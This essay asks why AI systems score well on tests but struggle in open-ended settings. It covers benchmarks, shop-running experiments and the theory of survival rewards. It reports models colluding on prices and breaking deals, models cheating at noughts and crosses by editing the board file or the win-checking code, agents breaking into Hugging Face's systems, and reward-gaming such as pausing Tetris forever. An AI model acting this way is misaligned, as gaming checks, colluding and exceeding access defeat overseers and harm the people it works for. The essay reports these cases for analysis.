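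Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours, which wasn't in the prompt. The official ARC-AGI-3 scores come from private games that the designers made unlike the public ones, so such training helps less, though it may still help.

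Even without that doubt, ARC-AGI-3 isn't an open world. Its designers wrote every rule, an action has the same effect each time, and no opponent changes tactics. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and don't represent the real world's open-endedness. Astra's success shows that a machine can quickly learn a closed world it hasn't seen before. That still matters for the openness hypothesis, which rested partly on the claim that machines cope badly with the unfamiliar.

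### The same games with and without the rules

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 70 new text games with and without hidden rules to isolate the effect of those rules. In each game, the player sees a short string of characters and can choose from a few actions. The player has to discover rules such as "lilies grow only on the graves of roses", and how to win. Many games include a practice mode for experiments.

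Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When the researchers gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, without any advice on strategy, it won 69. In the remaining game, it completed seven of the eight levels, up from two.

This is good evidence that hidden rules can make an otherwise manageable desk task very hard for a machine. It doesn't show that they hurt machines more than people, as Moravec's paradox requires, because nobody tested how much faster people would win if they were given the rules. The games were hard for people too, and some played for more than an hour without stopping. At least one person won each game at the first attempt, but the researchers recruited players partly through puzzle-solving communities. They also took the best result from several people but usually ran each model only once, and they counted a run as a loss if it reached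 its cost or time limit. Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49 on the levels that both completed.

Newer models did much better without the rules. Opus 5 won 50 games, and the models tested in the basic harness won 57 between them. They won only 9 of the 20 games in the two hardest groups, though the researchers had sorted the games by how hard they were for machines. Prime Agent, a more elaborate agent that runs on Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but did no better on those 20 than Opus 5 with the basic harness. That harness already preserved the models' reasoning between moves where it could, which may have left less to gain. The runs ended in August, before Astra's release.

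Battleday and colleagues also translated five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five in about as many steps as people took, although it had scored only 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. Reading the grid may therefore have been a large part of the difficulty. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued against this because a suitable harness let a model solve some games through the same interface. The translation result isn't conclusive either, because the public games are easier than the private ones, and whoever turns a picture into text has to decide which objects to mention, which the player would otherwise have to work out.

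### Running a business

Office work is also difficult because conditions can change while an agent is working. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, where new emails can alter a task halfway through, the best agent fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Running a business is harder still because each decision affects later ones for months.

Vending-Bench, by the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives a model a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year. It has to order stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers and pay daily fees, and some suppliers try to take advantage of it. A simulated year fills many millions of tokens, far more than most models can read at once, so the agent has to keep track of its own plans. The headline score is an average over five runs.

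In August 2026, Andon Labs reported on a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under false names. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began coordinating prices once they learned they would be competing on the same busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

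The result shows that a model can keep a business going for a simulated year against rivals that respond to its moves. It is hard to tell whether $11,182 is a good result without figures for people running the same business. The competitors' behaviour makes the test more open than ARC-AGI-3, because the designers can't list every email the models might send. But the designers did decide which events could occur and how sales respond to prices. The final balance also leaves out things that would matter to a real business, such as whether it agreed with rivals to fix prices, which is usually illegal.

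In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model looked for suppliers, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could do each of these jobs, but the shop lost money in its first phase because the model's mistakes and discounts added up. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

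The shop did better in the second phase. By then it had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles, all introduced together, so it's unclear which of them mattered. Better tools can make the job less open-ended, for example by requiring the model to look up an item's cost before quoting a price. The improvement could therefore have come partly from a more capable model and partly from a more structured job.

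Project Vend is a natural test of openness because customers could try anything, but not all of its known failures involved surprises. Any shopkeeper could foresee that customers would ask for discounts, and selling a drink for several times its cost requires no new idea. The model seems to have been too eager to please, which would also have lost it money in a closed world where people asked for favours.

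### Messy tasks and code that nobody would merge

Comparing shops with mathematics problems can't isolate the effect of openness, because the two differ in so many other ways. In a 2025 study for METR, Kwa and colleagues made a more controlled comparison within technical work. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", giving a task one point for each feature it had. The features include an environment that changes on its own, mistakes that the agent can't undo, limited resources, a need to seek out information, and the lack of an explicit scoring rule.

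The agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered their average success by roughly 8%. This supports the openness hypothesis better than most comparisons do, because it accounts for how long the tasks take people. But success rose about as fast over time on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so the study gives no reason to expect progress on messy work to stall. The tasks also covered a narrow range of messiness, averaging 3.2 out of 16 with none above 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

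A task can also look closed because its test leaves out part of what people want. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected correct code. METR has studied the opposite problem, code that passes the tests but that a project's maintainers wouldn't merge into the main version of the software. In August 2025 it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts at 18 real tasks from open-source projects, but when METR's staff reviewed a sample by hand, none of it was ready to merge. The usual faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

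In March 2026, METR asked maintainers to review newer agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human fixes. However, the agents had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments on rejected work and try again. A second attempt might have closed part of the gap.

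This shortfall has more to do with legibility than with unforeseen events. The project's files stay the same while the agent works, and its code passes the tests. But the agent lacks a complete account of what the maintainers will accept, some of which they may never have written down. A longtime contributor would know it. A skilled human programmer new to the project might also write working code that still needs changes.

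### Research questions without an answer key

Research is even more open-ended, because the researcher has to decide what would count as a useful result. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

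Here an agent seems to do better on the closed part of a project than on the open part. It can tell from error messages whether its code runs, but it gets no such feedback on whether an experiment answers the question or is worth doing. Two cases are weak evidence for a general claim about research, though. The judges had also worked on the questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Their rejection doesn't show how often they would have accepted work from a capable person given the same brief.

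### Progress on open tasks

The division between mind and body does not easily explain these results. Choosing stock, judging an experiment and writing code that fits a project need no more physical skill than solving a Tier 4 problem, yet in 2025 and 2026 models did them much less reliably. One possible reason is that these tasks are more open-ended. Another is their length, because a small mistake has far longer to grow over a year of shopkeeping. Training may also matter, since a research plan is much harder to score than the answer to a mathematics problem. METR's messiness ratings separate the effect of openness from that of length, but no study described here separates the effect of openness from that of training.

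Recent progress has been so fast that any of these failures may not last. The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months, and models went from failing most of ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of it in only about half a year. ARC-AGI-3 withheld its rules, unlike Tier 4, so hidden rules evidently don't guarantee slow progress. METR reported in August 2026 that agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had prepared those systems for the agents, so the break-in shows that agents can sometimes act effectively in an open setting.

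Much of the evidence of failure also comes from older models. Project Vend's unprofitable first phase and the 18 programming tasks date from 2025 and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. The research case studies are more recent, but they used Opus 4.8, which Opus 5 overtook within weeks. ARC Prize published Astra's score on the day of its release. Automatic scoring takes days, whereas a shop has to trade for months and reviewers need time to read the work. Part of the apparent difference between closed and open desk tasks may therefore come from comparing new models on the closed tasks with old models on the open ones.

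## Why survival is harder to score than a test

Scoring a shop's success takes much longer than scoring a mathematics answer, which suggests another explanation for Moravec's pattern. Machines may do well on intelligence tests and badly in the world because people can easily turn a test into a reward function but can't do the same for survival. Survival here means continuing to exist and function without rescue, as a wild animal does, in a world that nobody has arranged for that purpose.

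In its strongest form, the argument has three premises:

- Reinforcement learning makes a system better at whatever its reward function scores.
- A developer can easily write a reward function for an intelligence test that measures success accurately and gives the system enough feedback to learn from.
- No developer can write such a reward function for survival in an open world.

If all three are true, machines that learn from rewards should master tests long before they can look after themselves, no matter how old or new the skills involved are.

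### A survival reward in one line

The premise about survival is false if it only means that the reward is hard to write. One line is enough:

reward at each step = 1 if the agent is alive, 0 if it is dead

If an agent earns one point for every step it survives, its score is the number of steps it lives. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at each step lives for about 1,000 steps on average, and halving that risk doubles its average score. An intelligence test needs a longer reward function, because someone has to supply the right answer to every question.

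Rewards like this also work in practice. In cart-pole, a standard beginner's exercise, an agent moves a simulated cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns one point for every step until the pole falls, and simple learning programs soon master the task. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) includes survival time among the rewards that could lead a squirrel to develop perception and movement. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) accepts survival as the ultimate reward in principle, but warns that implementing it gets very complicated. Any difficulty must come from something the one-line reward leaves out.

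### What has to survive

The line doesn't define "alive" or specify what has to stay alive. A Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns. Rewarding the fish for each day it lives would teach it never to spawn, whereas rewarding it for living descendants would teach it to swim upstream and die. Rewarding it for the survival of all salmon that behave the same way could even favour giving up its own young to save those of similar fish.

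Whether something counts as surviving also depends on the timescale. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* gives the example of trilobites, whose way of life worked for more than 200 million years before they died out, partly because jawed fish hunted them. Every trilobite that left descendants succeeded by the standard of reproduction, even though the whole group eventually went extinct.

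The choice is even less obvious for software. If a program runs on a thousand computers, deleting one copy loses very little. If its developer retrains it, people could reasonably disagree about whether the old program has survived.

If a designer lets a simulator define survival, the definition may be strange. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a video game agent that lured an enemy into jumping off a platform with it. The agent scored points for killing the enemy, and the game didn't count the agent's death as a lost life, so the agent could repeat the trick until the session ended.

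A designer can settle most of these ambiguities by choosing what counts as survival. For example, the owner of a delivery robot can say it has survived if it still runs and can still make deliveries. Designers of intelligence tests similarly have to decide which abilities count as intelligence.

### The world behind the score

The difficulty of earning a survival reward depends on the environment. If the reward is one point per step, a robot in an empty room with a power socket gets full marks for doing nothing. In a forest, earning the same reward might require finding food, avoiding predators and preparing for winter. Silver and colleagues define a reinforcement learning problem as an environment together with a reward signal and an objective, such as the sum of the rewards. They count even the agent's body as part of the environment, so a one-line reward alone specifies very little of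 the problem.

An intelligence test includes most of its own environment, in the form of the questions, the permitted answers and the time limit. A developer who has the test and its answer key can therefore begin training. To train a system for survival, the developer first has to find or build a world with the right dangers.

A simulated world contains only the dangers its designers thought of, and learning systems often exploit its mistakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that in 1997 a researcher named Feldt used simulated evolution to design a system for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, because they exploited a loophole in how the program calculated the force on the aircraft's hook. *Specification gaming examples in AI* describes an agent that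 had to avoid monsters' fireballs in a simulation learned by a neural network. The agent survived only by exploiting the simulation's errors, moving in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting at all and sometimes made a fireball vanish as it formed.

The real world has no such errors, but fatal mistakes there destroy robots that are expensive to replace. If a robot costs $5,000 and training takes 10,000 fatal mistakes, the broken robots alone cost $50 million. A destroyed robot also can't learn from what happened, so someone has to record it and train another robot on the record.

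The need for a suitable world to test in is a much better reason to think survival is hard to score than the difficulty of defining "alive". This reason is especially strong for open worlds, but many useful machines need to survive only in a warehouse or on a few mapped streets, which are much easier to simulate.

### Late and rare deaths

Even in a perfect simulation, a reward of one point for each step survived gives the agent little to learn from. The agent earns the same point whether it is charging its battery or walking towards a cliff. It finds out that it made a mistake only when the points stop, which may be long afterwards.

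Discounting later rewards makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

With one point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that lives for ever scores 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. An agent that dies after 1,000 steps scores 99.996, so the algorithm gives almost no extra credit for immortality. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes.

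A factor closer to 1 extends the horizon:

| Discount factor | Total for an agent that lives for ever | Share lost by dying after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 90% |

Lehman and colleagues point out that a longer horizon slows learning, because the total reward then depends on more chance events and varies more between attempts. Some algorithms avoid discounting by maximising the average reward per step, but they often assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which rules out death.

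Deaths may also be too rare to learn much from. A household robot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each day will run for about 27 years on average before it is ruined, whereas a 100-question test gives 100 results in an afternoon. When a rare disaster occurs, it can have little effect on training because ordinary experience is so much more common. Lehman and colleagues contrast this with a child who touches a hot stove once and never does it again.

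A late reward doesn't always prevent learning, however. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, received no reward until the end of a game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues use it as their main example of a simple reward that produced many different skills. But a game of Go usually ends within a few hundred moves, and AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself. Every decisive game gave it both a win and a loss to compare. In a survival task, there might be only a few deaths to learn from in years of uneventful data.

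Agents can also learn to predict their future reward from what they observe. If a low battery has often come before death, the predicted reward falls as soon as the battery runs low, so the agent can learn that it has made a mistake without dying. But this requires earlier experience of running out of power, either the agent's own or another agent's. Silver and colleagues themselves write that learning from a very long stream of experience is impossible without feedback along the way. A survival reward arrives at every step, but it stays the same until the agent dies.

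Designers therefore usually add points for things that tend to go with survival, such as a charged battery or an undamaged arm, much as hunger and pain guide animals. This speeds up learning but makes the reward more complicated, because the designers have to decide how many points a full battery is worth compared with an undamaged arm. If they give the battery too many, the robot could learn never to leave its charger.

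### Damage that outlasts an episode

Training is usually split into episodes, such as one game or one walk across a room. Each episode begins from a fresh state, so any damage the agent does in one doesn't carry over to the next. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a robot that works slightly faster by wearing out its motors. The wear is too small to matter within an episode but adds up over the robot's life.

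Suppose a robot can cross a room in 57 seconds with a fast gait that uses up a thousandth of its motor's life, or in 60 seconds with a gentler gait that uses up a five-thousandth. If every training episode starts with a new motor, training for speed favours the fast gait. Once the robot is in use, that gait wears out the motor after 1,000 crossings instead of 5,000.

Small risks of sudden death add up in the same way. A shortcut with a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot barely lowers its average score per trip, and saving a few seconds may more than make up for it. But only about 37% of robots that take the shortcut on every trip would survive 1,000 trips.

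Treating the robot's whole life as a single episode would fix this, because the one-line survival reward would then penalise both the worn motor and the shortcut. But a long episode takes longer to simulate, and discounting gives little weight to consequences that come long after a decision. The designer can instead penalise wear at the end of each short episode, provided someone has measured how fast the parts wear out.

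Tests almost entirely avoid lasting consequences, because a program that answers one question badly is in no worse position to answer the next. Training on separate questions therefore matches how the test works. In long desk tasks such as running a shop, early mistakes do have lasting effects, so the difficulty comes from those effects, whether or not the agent has a body.

### Paused Tetris

One program learned to play Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. It identified values in the game's memory that tended to rise during play, such as the score, and searched for button presses that raised them. In Tetris, falling blocks pile up unless the player arranges them into complete rows. The program dropped the blocks quickly and badly, probably because each one earned a few points as it landed, and it never completed a row. Just before the next block would have ended the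 game, it paused the game and left it paused.

Pausing would also score well under a survival reward, though nobody had given the program one. If a paused step counts as a step alive, pausing earns a point per step forever, whereas playing on soon ends the game. A household robot could similarly score well by sitting on its charger all day.

Language models sometimes quit a game to avoid losing, even without any training on it. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models played noughts and crosses against a program. When told not to lose, they often quit rather than make moves that might lead to a loss.

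A designer can stop counting paused steps or remove the pause button, but an agent may then find some other way of doing nothing. Pausing can also be a good strategy. In Bubble Bobble, the same Nintendo program paused for about a thousand frames when it was in trouble, searched for a better plan, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. A blanket penalty for pausing would have discouraged this too.

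If survival is the goal, an agent that hides in a safe place has succeeded. Lehman and colleagues mention the coelacanth, a fish that has persisted for 400 million years, and bacteria have survived much longer without a brain. Such strategies count as failures only because people wanted something else, such as a robot that cleans the house or shows intelligence. A test doesn't reward inactivity, since a blank answer sheet usually scores nothing.

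### When averages mislead

A survival reward could instead count how many members of a type are alive, but maximising the average count can favour a type that nearly always dies out.

Suppose that two types of organism live in a place where good and bad years are equally likely and every organism experiences the same weather. Type A doubles its numbers in a good year but shrinks to 40% in a bad one. Type B grows by 10% in a good year and stays the same in a bad one:

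| | Good year | Bad year | Average multiplier | Typical growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | × 2 | × 0.4 | (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2 | √(2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.89 |
| Type B | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | (1.1 + 1.0)/2 = 1.05 | √(1.1 × 1.0) ≈ 1.05 |

The last column differs from the average because each year multiplies the population left by the year before. One good year and one bad year together multiply A by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, in either order, so A loses a fifth of its members every two years.

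If each type starts with 1,000 members, A averages about 6,200 members after ten years, and B about 1,630. But with five good years and five bad ones, A has only 328 members, while B has 1,611. A few very lucky runs raise A's average. A finishes ahead of B only if at least seven of the ten years are good, which happens about 17% of the time. Over 100 years, A needs at least 61 good ones, and the chance falls to about 2%.

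An algorithm that maximises average headcount would choose A. Lehman and colleagues point out more generally that the usual objective in reinforcement learning ignores how much results vary. They compare two taxis that both take 40 minutes on average, but one varies by up to 5 minutes either way and the other by up to 20. Someone with a plane to catch would prefer the first.

The mistake in the population example, however, lies in choosing headcount as the reward, not in using a reward at all. A designer could instead reward the logarithm of each year's growth:

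reward for the year = ln(members at the end / members at the start)

These rewards add up to the logarithm of total growth, so they account for the way growth multiplies from year to year. A averages (ln 2 + ln 0.4)/2 ≈ −0.11 a year and B averages (ln 1.1 + ln 1.0)/2 ≈ 0.05, so B scores higher. Giving one point for every year a type exists would also favour B, because B never shrinks and A usually dies out.

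To choose the right reward, a designer has to know which misfortunes would affect every organism at once, and this is especially hard to foresee in an open world. If each organism's good and bad years were independent of the others', a large population of A would grow by close to 20% a year, and headcount would be a sensible reward. Exam marks add up, so one wrong answer doesn't reduce the marks for the rest of the test.

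### "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind make the most ambitious case for rewards. They propose that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving "the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". A squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. On this view, perception, memory and social skill don't need separate rewards.

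"Reward is Enough" also suggests that the particular reward may matter little if the environment is rich enough. Its example is an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent tools, and eventually found a company. If so, a developer wouldn't need to find the perfect survival reward, since rewards based on survival time, hunger or even pebbles could all lead to intelligence. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles also has a reason to stay alive, because it can't collect any when it is dead.

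Critics doubt that the hypothesis is specific enough to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that the paper offers no specific evidence, only repeated claims that existing solutions are consistent with it. Once a behaviour has succeeded, it is easy to describe a reward that it served. Teaching slides from McGill University describe the paper more kindly as a thought experiment. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to relying on a single number and defends methods that keep several objectives separate.

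Even if the hypothesis is true, it leaves much of the argument about survival intact. Silver and colleagues say that the environment has to be complex, and they don't promise that an agent can learn from a reasonable amount of experience. They add that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Their optimism about rewards therefore depends on a world that makes intelligence necessary, and on learning methods that may not exist yet. Bacteria show that a rich environment doesn't always make intelligence necessary. Silver and colleagues could reply that bacteria face a different problem because they have different bodies and abilities, but then a developer has to know which bodies and worlds would produce the intelligence they want.

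### Which goals a reward can express

A separate objection is that some goals can't be reduced to one number. The opposite claim, that every goal can be, is called the reward hypothesis. In the computer scientist Richard Sutton's original version, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, whether this is true depends on what "goals" means.

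Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, made the question precise. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. They then prove that a reward based only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

- Completeness: any two histories are comparable, even if they turn out equally good.
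- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble with the same odds between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two possible futures only multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1.

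The goal of living as long as possible on average satisfies all five conditions. The factor in the last condition is 1, because an extra day at the start lengthens both futures by one day. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that survival in general is too complicated for a single number.

Other goals limit the risk of death. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but will accept at most a 1% chance of dying. It can stay in its burrow with no food and no risk, search nearby for 5 units of food at a 1% risk, or travel far for 12 units at a 2% risk. Its limit rules out the long trip, so it prefers to search nearby.

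Now the animal tosses a coin each day and stays at home on heads. If it searches nearby on tails, it averages 2.5 units at a 0.5% risk. If it takes the long trip on tails, it averages 6 units at a 1% risk. The long trip is now within the limit, so the animal prefers it. The coin toss has reversed the animal's preference, which violates independence. No reward that the animal maximises on average can reproduce this reversal, because the days at home add the same amount to both plans. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits can also violate continuity.

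Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that real organisms have goals of this kind. An animal has to keep its temperature, acidity and salt each within lethal limits, and more of one can't make up for a fatal lack of another. Their point is plausible, but a designer can deal with it by giving the algorithm a reward and a separate limit on risk, which researchers already study as a constrained Markov decision process. The designer might also decide that the limit itself is unreasonable, since it is odd for a coin toss to make a dangerous trip acceptable.

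Hamidi and Deacon also claim that survival fails the completeness condition. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and nobody can say which does it better. Similarly, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward can't represent goals whose parts have no common measure. But a robot's designer doesn't need to rank grass against grasshoppers. A reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for not surviving gives a complete ranking, in which all survivors are equal. Hamidi and Deacon would have to show that treating two survivors as equally good misses something the robot needs. Their objection is stronger against using a reward to describe evolution as a whole.

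Other failures occur because the reward depends only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no such reward can express certain tasks, and provides efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists. For example, suppose a guard robot must leave by the front door and return by the back, or the reverse. Let a and b be the rewards for leaving by the front and back doors, and c and d the rewards for returning by them. The acceptable trips earn a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable trips can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the robot's state includes the door it used to leave.

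Risk aversion can cause the same problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, averaging 1.5. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of exactly 1. An agent that dislikes variation strongly enough should choose the opposite, but it must remember the first number to do so. Adding that number to the state also solves this problem.

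*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows when Markovian rewards can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. A rule that a robot must always be able to get back to its charger is modal and obviously relevant to survival. These results identify goals that need a longer memory or more than one number, but they don't show that survival needs these more often than other goals do. A company may also want its exam-taking model to stay within a budget or avoid erratic answers.

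### Gamed tests

Tests can be hard to score too. In *Winning at All Cost*, the models' most common way of cheating at noughts and crosses was to edit the file that stored the board, for example by removing the opponent's pieces or giving themselves an extra turn. Less often, they changed the code that decided who had won, and some, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to replace the opponent with a weaker one. This happened even though the game is about as closed as an environment can be and its winning condition takes only a few lines of code. The study instructed the models rather than training them on a reward, but a system trained on wins could learn the same tricks. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also show that an automatic check can miss what people want.

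A test's answer key is an accurate verifiable reward if the goal is only to pass that test, and one point per step is just as accurate if the goal is only to stay alive in a particular simulator. Both become proxies when the developer wants something broader, such as intelligence or the ability to cope anywhere. It would therefore be unfair to treat the test's reward as perfect and the survival reward as imperfect.

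Developers can still usually fix a test faster than a simulator. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer in the answer key can correct it and rerun the model the same day. But a designer may discover that a simulator omits a danger only after a real machine encounters it, and may then have to model how that danger behaves.

### The narrower argument

The first premise, that reinforcement learning improves whatever the reward scores, correctly describes the goal of training, although learning can be slow or fail. But machines can also learn from human examples, as language models do, and could acquire some survival skills this way without anyone scoring survival. Silver and colleagues object that such a machine may be limited to what people have already shown it, which matters most when something new happens.

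Tests are easy to score when they have sound answer keys, though this doesn't extend to intelligence in general. A reward for survival can also be written down and expressed as a number. Training an agent to survive in an open world is difficult because developers lack enough realistic dangers to train it on, and a reward for survival alone gives slow and infrequent feedback on how the agent deals with them.

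This narrower claim predicts that machines will learn to survive wherever developers can simulate the relevant dangers accurately and cheaply. The racing drones that trained in simulators fit this prediction. Machines should also struggle with desk work that has late and lasting consequences, such as running a business, even though it involves no physical danger. The claim therefore explains Moravec's examples less by the difference between mind and body than by how often a machine can fail and how much it can learn from each failure.

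## How evolution favours survivors without a reward function

Animals cope with open-ended environments, although nobody simulated the dangers for them or rewarded them for staying alive. Evolution requires only that organisms differ and that some leave descendants while others don't. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* argues that this process handles unforeseen situations better than reinforcement learning does, and that machine learning could borrow from it.

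### Filters and rewards

A reward scores what a learner does so that the learner can improve, whereas a filter only removes what fails. Suppose a drought kills every plant in a field except a few with unusually deep roots. The plants receive no signal they could use to improve, and even the survivors get no measure of how close they came to dying. But the next generation grows from the survivors' seeds, so more of its plants have deep roots. Nobody had to foresee the drought or decide how to score root depth. The field did have to contain some deep-rooted plants before the drought.

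Hamidi and Deacon describe survival as a threshold that an organism either meets or doesn't, with no signal about which change would help. They point out that filtering can also happen within one lifetime. The immune system recombines pieces of DNA partly at random to make many different cells, and those that happen to recognise an invader multiply. The immune system can therefore respond to substances that neither the person nor any ancestor has met.

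A filter and a reward differ less sharply than this suggests, because survivors also vary in how many offspring they leave. If one type leaves three surviving offspring per parent and another leaves two, the first will outnumber the second by about 3,300 to one after 20 generations, starting from equal numbers. A population can therefore change much as if a score were guiding it, although no organism receives that score and nobody has to design it.

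### Four mechanisms

Lehman and colleagues argue that four mechanisms together enable evolution to handle unforeseen dangers. They compare each organism to a bet on how to survive in the future, although no one plans these bets.

A bet succeeds only as long as the lineage persists, so the test never ends. A type that does well on average can still vanish in a run of bad years, like type A in the earlier example. Repeated disasters can also favour general toughness, even if no two are alike. Suppose 1,000 hardy types each have a 90% chance of surviving any new disaster, while 99,000 others have a 50% chance. After ten disasters, about 349 hardy types and 97 others remain, so the hardy share rises from 1% to 78%. This works only if the same quality helps in every disaster. A thick shell that protects against predators may be useless against disease.

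Organisms also keep diversifying, partly because a new way of life lets them avoid competitors or predators. If a world contains only one type of organism, with a 5% chance of surviving a disaster, all life there will probably die out. With 100 types that each have an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

When one species adapts, it changes the environment of other species. When trees evolve high branches, for example, they create a new opportunity for an animal with a long neck. No organism can anticipate how all the others will change, so evolution keeps producing both unforeseen situations and the organisms that have to face them.

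The fourth mechanism is that almost any part of an organism can change, including how it learns. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, a crude rule that also works for many animals they have never met. Mammals have quick fear responses that rely on simple visual features. These responses often produce false alarms, but a false alarm does much less harm than missing a predator. Some changes are easier than others. A mutation can give a person six working fingers on each hand, because the genome can reuse its instructions for growing a finger. A lineage that can vary in useful ways has a better chance of keeping up with a changing world. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, researchers usually choose the network and the learning algorithm in advance, and neither changes if the agent meets a situation that doesn't suit them.

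Lehman and colleagues call the evolutionary approach "diversify-and-filter", and they think markets and science largely work the same way. They call the usual approach in machine learning "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect as many problems as they can, add variations they expect, train one system until it handles them all, and release it into a world that keeps changing. Diversify-and-filter instead tests existing candidates against new problems as they arise.

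Lehman and colleagues suggest a few ways to combine the two. Researchers could train many different policies on ordinary situations and then discard the ones that fail on rare cases. They could also train competing language models on text in the order people wrote it, so that text from each new period tests models trained on earlier text. The paper reports no results for these proposals. Lehman and colleagues are not recommending ordinary evolutionary algorithms. Most of those search for the best solution to a fixed problem, and their populations soon converge on similar designs.

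### The zebra mussel

Lehman and colleagues' main example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes of North America in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes, even though natural selection had never tested it in those lakes. They suggest that the mussel's general way of living matters most, because it still works when the details change.

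It is hard to say how unfamiliar the lakes were. The mussel already fed by filtering fresh water, so the open sea would have been a harder test. A species can also spread even if most of its young die, whereas the owner of a household robot wants that particular robot to survive. Lehman and colleagues say that even a full-scale nuclear war would be unlikely to end evolution on Earth. That may be true, but some species would still die out in the war.

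### Inner rewards

Natural selection changes a lineage over generations, but an animal has to find food and avoid danger within its own lifetime, and it can't learn from its own death. Animals have therefore evolved proxy rewards, such as the pleasure of eating and the pain of an injury. A genome is also too small to hold a map of every fruit tree, but it can easily encode a liking for sweetness.

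Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which inner rewards would serve an animal best. They simulated a creature in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their locations changed only between lives. The creature could take a step, eat or drink. Each meal stopped its hunger for one time step, and every step without hunger added one point to its fitness. Drinking added no points, but a thirsty creature couldn't eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

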